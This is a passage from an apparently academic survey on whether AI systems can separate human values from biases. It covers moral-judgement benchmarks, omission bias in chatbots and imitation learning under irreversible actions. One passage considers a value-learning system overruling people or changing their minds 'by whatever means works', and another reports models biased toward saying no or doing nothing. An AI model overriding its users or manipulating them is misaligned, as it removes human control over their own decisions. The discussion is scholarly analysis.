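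One reading is that Nora values lives but also thinks killing is worse than letting die. Each death counts as −1, and killing counts as a further −3.5, though any penalty between 3 and 4 would fit her answers. A second reading is that she cares only about the number of deaths, but a bias makes harmful acts seem 3.5 worse to her than they are. The last reading is that her values are the opposite of those in the first. She wants people to die, and prefers that someone kill them, but she always approves of the option that is worst by her own values.

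| Reading | Reward for moving the line | Reward for leaving it | How Nora reaches her verdict | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −4.5 | −2 | Approves the higher reward | Leave the line |
| Bias | −1 | −2 | Subtracts 3.5 from any harmful act, then approves the higher total | Move the line |
| Reversed | +4.5 | +2 | Approves the lower reward | Move the line, and kill elsewhere if it can |

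All three readings predict the same verdict here, and all predict that Nora will change her mind at five patients. Asking her about more cases would give a more precise figure than 3.5, but it would not show whether that figure belongs in her reward function or in her planner. Psychologists often put it in the planner and call it omission bias, while many moral philosophers put it in the reward function because they believe that killing really is worse than letting die. More verdicts from Nora can't settle this disagreement because it is a moral one.

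A system that imitates Nora's verdicts needs only π, so nobody has to decide which reading is right. It will condemn moving the line in any case. If the 3.5 is a mistake, the system will copy it, and two patients will die instead of one. A system that infers her values could correct the mistake, but only if someone has first decided that it is one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a decision a normative assumption. It is a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and it can't be derived from observation alone. They see the need for one as an instance of the is-ought problem.

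A wrong normative assumption can be worse than none. If killing is worse than letting die, the imitator gets this case right, while the system that "corrected" Nora kills a patient.

People's values may still be knowable, since people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Because the theorems apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation. Many of these are so obvious that nobody states them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are more contentious, such as a rule that moral values outweigh matters of taste, or that a person's unconscious prejudices don't count. Gorman and Armstrong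 think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand. Any method that claims to separate values from mistakes therefore needs a source for its assumptions.

### Assuming that people are rational with some noise

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It states that people choose better options more often, with probabilities

P(*a*) ∝ e^(β*Q*(*a*)),

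where *Q*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person and β measures how reliably they choose well. This excludes two of the three absurd pairs. Someone who tends to choose what is better for them cannot be pursuing their goals backwards, and someone who valued nothing would act at random. The greedy pair survives, because a person who wants everything they do is perfectly rational.

Noisy rationality also treats every consistent mistake as a value. Noise can make someone less consistent, but unlike a bias, it never makes the worse option the more likely one. Suppose Nora cares only about the number of deaths, but a bias leads her to condemn moving the line in ten similar cases. Under noisy rationality, the chance of those answers would be 1 in 1,024 if β were zero and she answered at random, and smaller still if β were positive. A method that assumes noisy rationality will therefore soon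 be almost certain that she disvalues killing for its own sake.

Steinhardt and Evans show the same failure with procrastination. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. After six days of delay, a model that assumes noisy rationality infers with high confidence that Alice doesn't care about the task, whereas a model that allows that she may give too much weight to the present never becomes confident of this.

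False beliefs cause a similar problem. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Better prediction does not reliably fix such errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that attributes this to enjoyment of boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that even a small error elsewhere in that model could make its predictions less accurate overall.

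People are better at recognising mistakes. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a character walking through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one video, the character used a key too early and could no longer reach the red gem. People realised at that moment that it wanted the red gem. In a model that assumed noisy rationality, the estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach. A model that allowed for short-sighted plans and slips matched people's guesses much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across all the videos, but its designers had built the kinds of mistakes into it.

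### Learning the planner from known rewards

If choosing a model of human error by hand is risky, perhaps a system can learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of doing this with simulated people who moved around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were overconfident or underconfident. The first method trained a neural network to imitate their planning on 7,000 tasks where their rewards (what they wanted) were known, then used that network to infer their rewards on another 1,000 tasks. The second method had no known rewards. It started with a network that planned almost perfectly, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the behaviour.

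Shah and colleagues measured how much reward, as a share of the maximum, a machine would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. Averaged over the simulated people, the share was 89.5% for the method with known rewards, 79.7% for a network that assumed noisy rationality, and 67.0% for one that assumed perfect rationality. The method without known rewards reached about 86%, but roughly zero when the researchers left out its nearly perfect starting point, as the theorems suggest. This method worked because it assumed that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

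The results disappointed Shah and colleagues because the networks planned inaccurately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% and the learned planners only about 86% or 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Their averages are more favorable to learning than this conclusion suggests, since the exact algorithm earned only 71.9% over all the simulated people. Better networks should also reduce the loss.

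The greater difficulty is applying this method to morality. The developer must already know what the person wants on some tasks, and the method assumes that people plan in the same way on similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases for different tasks. A developer might safely assume that Nora wants to win at chess, but could learn little from her play about whether she overrates the badness of killing. To learn that, the developer would need moral cases in which her true values were known, which would require having already decided whether the 3.5 was a mistake.

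Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences face a version of this problem. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies annotators who favour some irrelevant feature of a reply, such as a signature that suggests the writer's sex or race. In an experiment with simulated annotators, a standard training method raised a model's probability of using the favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96. The paper's alternative method, which gives each annotator a separate bias parameter, removed 81% to 95% of that shift.

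Ferrara and colleagues also prove that, with enough overlap in what the annotators judged, the votes determine the difference between any two annotators' biases but not the average bias. This is because raising everyone's bias and lowering the feature's true value by the same amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged. For instance, if Nora penalises killing by 3.5 and another annotator by 1.5, their votes reveal the difference of 2, but not whether the correct penalty is 3.5, 1.5 or zero. A developer has to choose, and Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision".

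### Experimenting on people

A developer can also do more than watch. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who repeatedly chooses between slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. Suppose a machine pays out half the time, and the player remembers every win correctly but misremembers one loss in five as a win, so the machine seems to pay out 60% of the time. A player with an accurate memory whose machine really does pay out 60% of the time will make the same pattern of choices, so an observer cannot tell the two players apart, however long they watch.

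An observer can sometimes tell mistakes from values by intervening. If the observer secretly makes one machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will give up on it, but a player with a strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favourite machine, will keep playing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the biased player starts out confident enough, a long enough run of losses identifies the bias with as little error as the observer wants. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the player already believes. For example, someone who overlooks some wins but never misremembers a loss will react to the losing streak just as an unbiased player does.

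This is progress on a particular kind of mistake, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, because π already includes how a person would respond to every possible experiment. The test works because the observer considers only two kinds of player and knows in advance what the bias would look like. In Nora's case, the developer would need an experiment in which someone with a bias against acting responds differently from someone with a principle against killing, but the two might well respond the same way.

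### Asking people about their own mistakes

The obvious next step is to ask Nora why she disapproves of the act. If she says she knows two deaths are worse than one but can't bring herself to approve, her answer supports interpreting her disapproval as a bias. If she says killing is worse than letting die, her answer supports interpreting it as a value.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof that records of a person's past may not be enough to determine what the person prefers. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records, but the person prefers moving the line in one world and leaving it in the other. A procedure that sees only the records must give each answer with the same probability in both worlds. Its probabilities of answering "move" and "leave" cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one world it is right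 no more than half the time. More records of the same kind don't help, but a direct and reliable statement of the person's preference does.

It is hard to know whether a declaration is reliable. Nora's answer when asked is another entry in the lookup table, and the indifferent planner fits it as easily as everything else she does. A developer who takes her statement as evidence of her values is making a normative assumption. The assumption is sensible and much easier to defend than most, but people's views of their own rationality are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by the psychologists Slovic and Tversky, which used choices between gambles where many people break a standard rule of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their values can also change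 with the order of the questions, and people often fail to notice their own biases. If Nora calls her verdict a bias after a lecture by a utilitarian and a principle after a lecture by a Kantian, the developer has to decide which statement to believe.

Observing a person's thinking might help where their statements fail. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are negatives of each other, and both explain the call. If an observer could see her thinking and found that she was calculating the odds and calling when they favoured her, the observer would know that she wanted the money. But because brain processes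 aren't labelled, the observer would first have to work out which one represented her chance of winning.

### What a language model knows about psychology

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human error, including psychology textbooks, novels and arguments in which people accuse one another of being irrational, so they may have learned many of the normative assumptions that people share. One way to use this knowledge is to have a language model suggest what a person might want and estimate how likely each of their actions would be if they wanted it. Probability theory can then be used to infer what the person wants from what they do. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested a system of this kind and found that it could draw sensible conclusions about simulated agents' preferences.

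Such a system is only as good as the model's predictions of how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's actual choices in nearly 10,000 problems involving gambles, such as choosing between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected winnings, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with them. GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices had a correlation of 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what the humans had chosen.

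Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models read about someone taking one sweet instead of two others, for instance, and judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked that sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's. People tend to interpret others' choices as rational, even though those choices often aren't, and the model had apparently learned to make the same assumption.

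The high correlation is encouraging for value learning because it suggests that a language model can supply shared normative assumptions without anyone having to write them down. But if the shared assumption is that people mostly intend what they do, the model will mistake errors for values. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an example involving two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. When people chose "28 Tenits over 26 Tanas", ChatGPT-4o inferred every time that they preferred Tenits, although the choice did not reflect a preference between the currencies.

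The models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the problems were artificial. Later evidence is more mixed, though it concerns the choices models make themselves, not their predictions of people's choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models generally follow expected utility. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational answers to questions about beliefs.

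Training on human choices can correct a model's tendency to overestimate how rational people are. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They computed the loss only on people's responses, so the model, called Centaur, learned to predict what participants did, not what the experimenters had written. On participants it had not seen, Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to what the person actually did (an average log loss of 0.44), compared with 56% for the original Llama (0.58) and 57% for specialised psychological models (0.56). It also predicted behaviour in kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including one on moral decisions.

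Centaur is the nearest thing so far to the lookup table in the easy goal inference problem, but it does not solve the problem. Its training rewards it as much for predicting a careless choice as a careful one, and its output does not show which is which. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether predicting people's behaviour is evidence of sharing the mechanisms behind it.

A good predictor can still help researchers find a planner. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study how people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler theory did not, and arrived at a short formula that fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. People seemed to balance the number of good ratings against the opinion of the most reliable expert. The formula describes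 what people do, but whether they are making a mistake depends on what they wanted, because their method may be a poor way to find the best product but a good way to find a decent one without much effort.

A language model's knowledge is most useful where people already agree on what counts as a mistake, as with the parents who refuse water to a feverish child. In Nora's case, the model's training text includes both the psychologists who call her verdict a bias and the philosophers who defend it. The model can explain both views well, but a developer who lets it choose between them is relying on whichever assumption its training happened to reinforce.

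### The danger of succeeding

If a developer does manage to separate people's values from their mistakes, the resulting system contains information about where people are easiest to exploit. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Watching is worthwhile for the user only if the video matches their preferences closely enough to be better than what they could otherwise be doing.

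A service that knew everything about its users and tried to maximise viewing got them to finish the video about 77% of the time, but left them worse off, with an average reward of −2.4. A service with the same knowledge that instead chose the video each user would most prefer got them to finish only 46% of the time, but gave an average reward of about +3. Among the services that tried to maximise viewing, the one that initially knew only users' preferences did the least harm, and the one that initially knew only their irrationalities did the most, because at first it could only exploit those irrationalities.

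Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and working backwards to their values. The simulation gives this limited support, because its users and their weaknesses are invented and the harm comes from a service designed to maximise viewing. The advice is also hard to follow, since by their own account a system that learns values from behaviour needs some model of how people go wrong. They think developers will have to use trial and error, adding normative assumptions and watching what the system does, and that it would be dangerous for the system to become powerful before developers finish.

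A system with the right values might still override people's mistaken decisions. If Nora's verdict comes from a bias, a machine that serves her true values has a reason to move the oxygen line over her objections, or to change her mind by whatever means works. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that if people are irrational, the robot that best serves their preferences will overrule them. A developer who finds that unacceptable must also assume that people's control over their own decisions has value even when they decide badly.

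## Which human errors do models of moral judgement reproduce?

A model of moral judgement can inherit a mistake from the people whose verdicts it learned, make one that no person would make, or acquire one in post-training. Only inherited mistakes directly support the objection that imitation copies human errors along with human values. To find out where a mistake comes from, researchers have to ask people the same questions, and preferably also ask the model as it was before post-training, but few have done both.

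### Half a glass and an extra thousand dollars

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a utility function on ETHICS to score how pleasant scenarios were, and they reported two errors in it. It scored "half full" at 0.2 and "half empty" at −1.7, although the two phrases describe the same amount. It also scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000.

People would share the error about the glass. For example, they rate minced beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Under the formula behind the model's training loss, a gap of 1.9 means an 87% chance that people will find the half-full version more pleasant, which may be about right as a forecast of what people say. Preferring the half-full version may not be a mistake, since someone who calls a glass half empty is often hinting that it used to be fuller.

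Nobody who wanted money would prefer the smaller prize. The annotators ranked scenarios side by side, but the model scores each scenario on its own, so it never compares the two sums. An agent that maximised this utility function would choose the smaller prize over $1,000 because of this scoring method, not because of anyone's values or biases.

Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found in 2022 that language models could outscore people on ethics datasets and still make basic moral errors that people rarely make (cited in Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, *Discerning What Matters*, 2026). The researchers could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a scenario without changing anything that mattered morally.

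### Delphi's implicit moral theory

Delphi learned from individual judgements rather than stated principles. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) uses questionnaires that psychologists give to people to investigate which principles it had picked up. Delphi can only label a statement good, bad or neutral, so the researchers turned many of the items into ten statements each and counted how often it agreed. One item about whether social acceptance makes an act right became statements such as "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong".

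Delphi's answers favoured personal autonomy over religion and community, and care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. Younger Americans and American liberals tend to have the same priorities. The annotators probably did too, since many came from a platform whose crowdworkers are younger and more liberal than the US public, though Fraser and colleagues had demographic figures for only some of the datasets. Here Delphi does seem to have copied its annotators. Whether it copied an error depends on whether they were wrong to care less about loyalty, which a questionnaire can't show.

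On the utilitarianism questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every item about giving everyone's welfare equal weight, and with no item about harming someone for the greater good, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. It also gave firmer verdicts on acts than on failures to act, most of which it labelled neutral. This asymmetry resembles Nora's reluctance to move the oxygen line, and it too could be either a value or a bias.

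Some of Delphi's answers came from misreading the statement. It almost always agreed with statements like "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently because it treated "sometimes" as part of "always". A person would usually take the speaker to mean "sometimes but not always".

Fraser and colleagues also expected averaging over annotators to leave Delphi with inconsistent principles. This can happen even when every annotator is consistent. In an invented example, Sam stayed at home when a friend was moving house, and three people answer three questions about it.

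| Annotator | Did Sam promise to help? | Would such a promise bind someone who was tired? | Was staying at home wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained on the majority answers learns that Sam broke a binding promise and did nothing wrong, a combination that none of the three annotators believes. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar consider it highly probable that a population's combined moral judgements will be inconsistent or unreasonable in places, and an agent that followed them would be too.

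### Biases that models share with people

There is good evidence that models reproduce some human biases. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that people and language models both blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same act. The models did so even in a newly written scenario, so they were not just repeating published results, though the mechanism behind the bias may differ between models and people. *A moral Turing test* reports that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, departed from utilitarian verdicts under the same framings of harm as people do, and may have done so more strongly.

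Language models commonly exaggerate human biases. People judge strangers' characters from their faces, and *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o does too, and that its bias is larger than people's when it judges competence. The difference persisted when a nine-point rating scale replaced the choice between two faces.

One likely cause of exaggeration is the way models turn predictions into answers. A model may correctly predict that 70 of 100 people will call an act wrong, but if it then gives its most probable answer, it will call the act wrong every time. Even a model that predicts people perfectly can therefore give more biased answers than they do. This can't fully explain the exaggeration, since the bias about faces also appeared on the rating scale.

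### Doing nothing and saying no

The most thorough comparison of models with people is by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They looked for two biases that are easy to confuse. Omission bias is a preference for the option that requires no action. Yes–no bias is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" as an answer, regardless of what the question means.

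Suppose you are in an important meeting when your roommate needs help. A model with only omission bias will answer "no" to "Do you leave the meeting?" and "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting?", because staying changes nothing. A model that tends to say "no" may answer "no" to both, which is contradictory. If the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, omission bias favours staying to help.

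The first of the four studies used 13 moral dilemmas, including assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Cheung and colleagues gave them to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample. The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The third, with another 491 people, adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

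The models' omission bias was very large on questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, so testing only the second case would have overstated their altruism.

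Rewording the question also changed the models' answers more than people's. On the Reddit dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues asked both whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they were wrong *not* to do it. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no", and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that people showed neither omission bias nor a bias towards "no" on these everyday cases. Omission bias is well known in psychology, so the models may have exaggerated a human tendency, but their bias towards "no" had no counterpart in the human answers.

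In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot Meta made from it, and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on people's choices. Only the chatbot had the biases.

The two versions that learned only to predict people lacked the biases, which counts against the simplest form of the conflation charge. The evidence from the base model is weaker, because base models often answer direct questions erratically and random answers can hide a bias. Centaur's result is harder to dismiss, since it was trained to predict human choices. But these results come from one family of models, and others may differ.

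People still contributed to the chatbot's biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from tuning the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. A person rating replies may well prefer one that advises against anything drastic, and a model trained on many such ratings could learn to advise against acting even when inaction does more harm. It would then have learned what people like to hear from a chatbot, which reflects their values less closely than their judgements of right and wrong do. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

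### Omission bias in newer models

Later work suggests that the bias towards inaction varies widely between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that decides by the outcome should act in only one of the two versions. The table gives results for five models, in percent.

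| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both versions a quarter of the time, and action in both equally often, so the difference between these two columns is more informative than either figure alone. Claude, DeepSeek and GLM lean clearly towards inaction, while Grok and GPT-4o lean slightly towards action. GPT-4o was also tested in Cheung and colleagues' study, so a result for one set of dilemmas may not hold for another. These dilemmas were also unusually hard, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which simulated followers of different moral theories wanted opposite outcomes.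 On a random sample from the full collection, the five models chose inaction in both versions 7.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.6% on these harder ones.

In every dilemma, inaction corresponds to the answer "no", so the benchmark cannot distinguish a tendency to say "no" from a preference for inaction, the two biases that Cheung and colleagues separated. It also has no human comparison group. Some people would defend inaction in both versions because they believe they should neither order a killing nor interfere with a friend's decision.

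Size and reasoning both affected the results for eight other models. Llama 3.1 chose inaction in both versions 49.1% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step, the average rate fell from 30.0% to 14.0%. Only half of this drop came from more consistent answers, because the models also chose action in both versions more often. Asking them to argue against their first answer, a technique meant to correct people's biases, raised the average to 40.4%.

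Models trained to reason before they answer may be less reluctant to act. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from the same company. GPT-4o approved of diverting the trolley 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o approved of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley 0% of the time and o1-mini 40.1%. In a three-option trolley problem reported in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, 39.2% of people chose to do nothing, while both ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet chose to act.

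### Changing the labels

Relabelling the options, an even smaller change than rewording the question, can alter a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work that had asked models to choose between two outcomes. According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, the models faced dilemmas that a self-driving car might encounter, such as whether to hit pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill the passengers. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed some answers. The way researchers presented the options had also distorted the earlier results.

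No plausible human value or bias depends on whether an option is labelled with a letter or a number. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". This affects critics as much as supporters, because the labels may produce either an apparent human prejudice in a model or apparent agreement with people. Researchers who report either result need to vary the format before drawing conclusions about morality.

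Sensitivity to presentation is not always a fault. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey in which people favoured breaking a rule 56.8% of the time in deliberately ambiguous cases, and significantly more often when the researchers added a detail about consequences, emotions or relationships. Such details may be good reasons to judge differently, so a model that ignored them would look more consistent but be worse at moral judgement.

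### Picking out what matters

Test scenarios usually contain little besides the morally relevant details. Outside tests, someone first has to pick out the relevant details, such as a stranger's injury, from irrelevant ones, such as the day of the week. Kilov and colleagues suspected that standard scenarios let models skip this step, and ran two experiments to find out how much that matters.

In the first, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to twelve published scenarios. For each scenario, they had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. They judged four of the models significantly better than the human respondents at picking out relevant features, and none of the six significantly worse on any task.

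For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and left the important details among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were now significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the important details, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. The models could still give reasons and reach conclusions as well as people.

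In the first experiment, an assessor had about a 53% chance of preferring Claude's choice of features to the human one, and in the second about 41%. For GPT-4o, the chance was 58% in the first experiment, and in the second there was no significant difference between its choices and the human ones. These changes are modest, but a system that overlooks an injury may do a lot of harm even if it reasons well about what it does notice.

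The human standard was higher than it sounds, because the researchers selected the best of several human responses to each scenario. The new scenarios contained more irrelevant detail than the old ones and, unlike them, could not have appeared in the models' training data, so the experiments cannot show which difference lowered the scores. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people in the second experiment, perhaps because noticing what matters takes no special training or because ordinary assessors don't recognise better responses. All six models have since been superseded.

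Whatever the cause, a model that misses a relevant detail ordinary people notice has not copied that error from them. A benchmark like ETHICS can barely detect such errors, because it was built on the assumption that each scenario contains all the information needed to judge it.

### Matching verdicts and moral competence

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on ethics. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. Researchers in 33 papers also asked for justifications, but none checked whether a justification was the real basis for the verdict. Only one paper, about text-based games, gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the morally relevant details.

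Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to explain why agreement with people is not enough. Many people believe that multiplication always makes a number larger. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce this mistake, and a test that used people's answers as the standard would mark it correct. Moral questions often have no independent standard to check answers against. Snoswell and colleagues would therefore test whether a system is reasonable, meaning that it avoids indefensible verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

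*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. It calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. A model's training data probably includes the famous dilemmas and many commentaries on them, so a thoughtful answer may come from good reasoning or only from reproducing that material.

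To tell the difference, they propose testing models on cases so unusual that a model cannot have read about them, and changing one detail of a case at a time. For example, a competent model should find lying to a spouse acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but its judgement should not depend on whether it is Tuesday. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, adds that they also want researchers to vary the question format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

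*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the features a model treats as morally relevant stay the same when irrelevant details change. The test doesn't require researchers to decide which answer is right or to use a second model as a judge, whose competence would be just as uncertain. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes to measure competence through structural conditions instead of a comparison with people.

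Competence matters most in an agent that will face untested situations. Haas and colleagues regard it as probably the best evidence that such an agent will continue to perform well.

### How much of this is copying?

Some models discount animals' interests less than American adults do, which suggests that they do not simply copy human attitudes. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* gave several models a questionnaire on which higher scores mean a stronger tendency to discount those interests. American adults average about 3.6 out of 7, while the models scored between 1.8 (DeepSeek-R1) and 3.3 (Llama 4 Maverick). Russo found that when models give moral advice, they often cite the same values as people but rely heavily on a narrower set.

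The critics' argument about conflation concerns a model that predicts people perfectly, and these assistants are far from perfect predictors. They exaggerate some human biases, show others more weakly than people do, and make errors of their own. The evidence supports the critics' warning against treating a model's raw verdicts as a moral standard, but only partly supports their explanation that the model has copied people's mistakes. Post-training is a better explanation for the biases that Cheung and colleagues studied.

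Better models and post-training could remove many of these faults, and the weaker bias in larger models is encouraging. But developers would have to decide which faults to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some human biases are useful shortcuts, and that choosing which a model should keep is itself an ethical decision.

The methods that revealed these faults cannot detect a prejudice that the model applies consistently. Researchers detect omission bias and sensitivity to labels by changing the question and finding that the model's answers contradict each other. A model that defended slavery in every wording and under every label would therefore pass these tests.

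## Does any safety guarantee survive when actions cannot be undone?

When a model gives a wrong verdict on a benchmark, it loses one mark, and the mistake doesn't affect the next question. An agent's mistake changes the situation in which it has to act next, and some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a clerk who manages a clinic's patient records. If the model files a record in the wrong folder, someone can move it back, but deleting the only copy is an irreversible action because no one can restore the record.

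The informal argument that imitators are safe because they act as people do depends on how closely they imitate people and for how long. Researchers have proved theorems about both, but most assume that the learner can try again.

### Why most guarantees assume restarts

An agent that can learn only by trying things has no safe way to start. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent does not know which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is a version of the problem in which it ends up in Hell at least half the time.

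Most theorems avoid this problem by assumption, many by dividing the agent's life into episodes that start afresh. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare this to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash, and point out that an agent with only one car needs a different guarantee. An accurate simulator can supply the restarts, but not every job has one. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients, since nobody can simulate everything a client might want and a ruined relationship can't be restarted.

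Other theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always recover from an error. Some measure only how well the agent does from whatever state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

An agent that cannot assume its errors are recoverable must either know in advance which actions are safe or ask someone. Asking suits imitation learning well, because there is already a demonstrator to ask.

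### How small errors compound

Restarts alone do not make an imitator reliable within an episode. The imitator may pick the wrong action even in the kinds of situation the demonstrator faced. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a single mistake can lead the imitator into situations the demonstrator never faced, where the training data is no help and another mistake is more likely.

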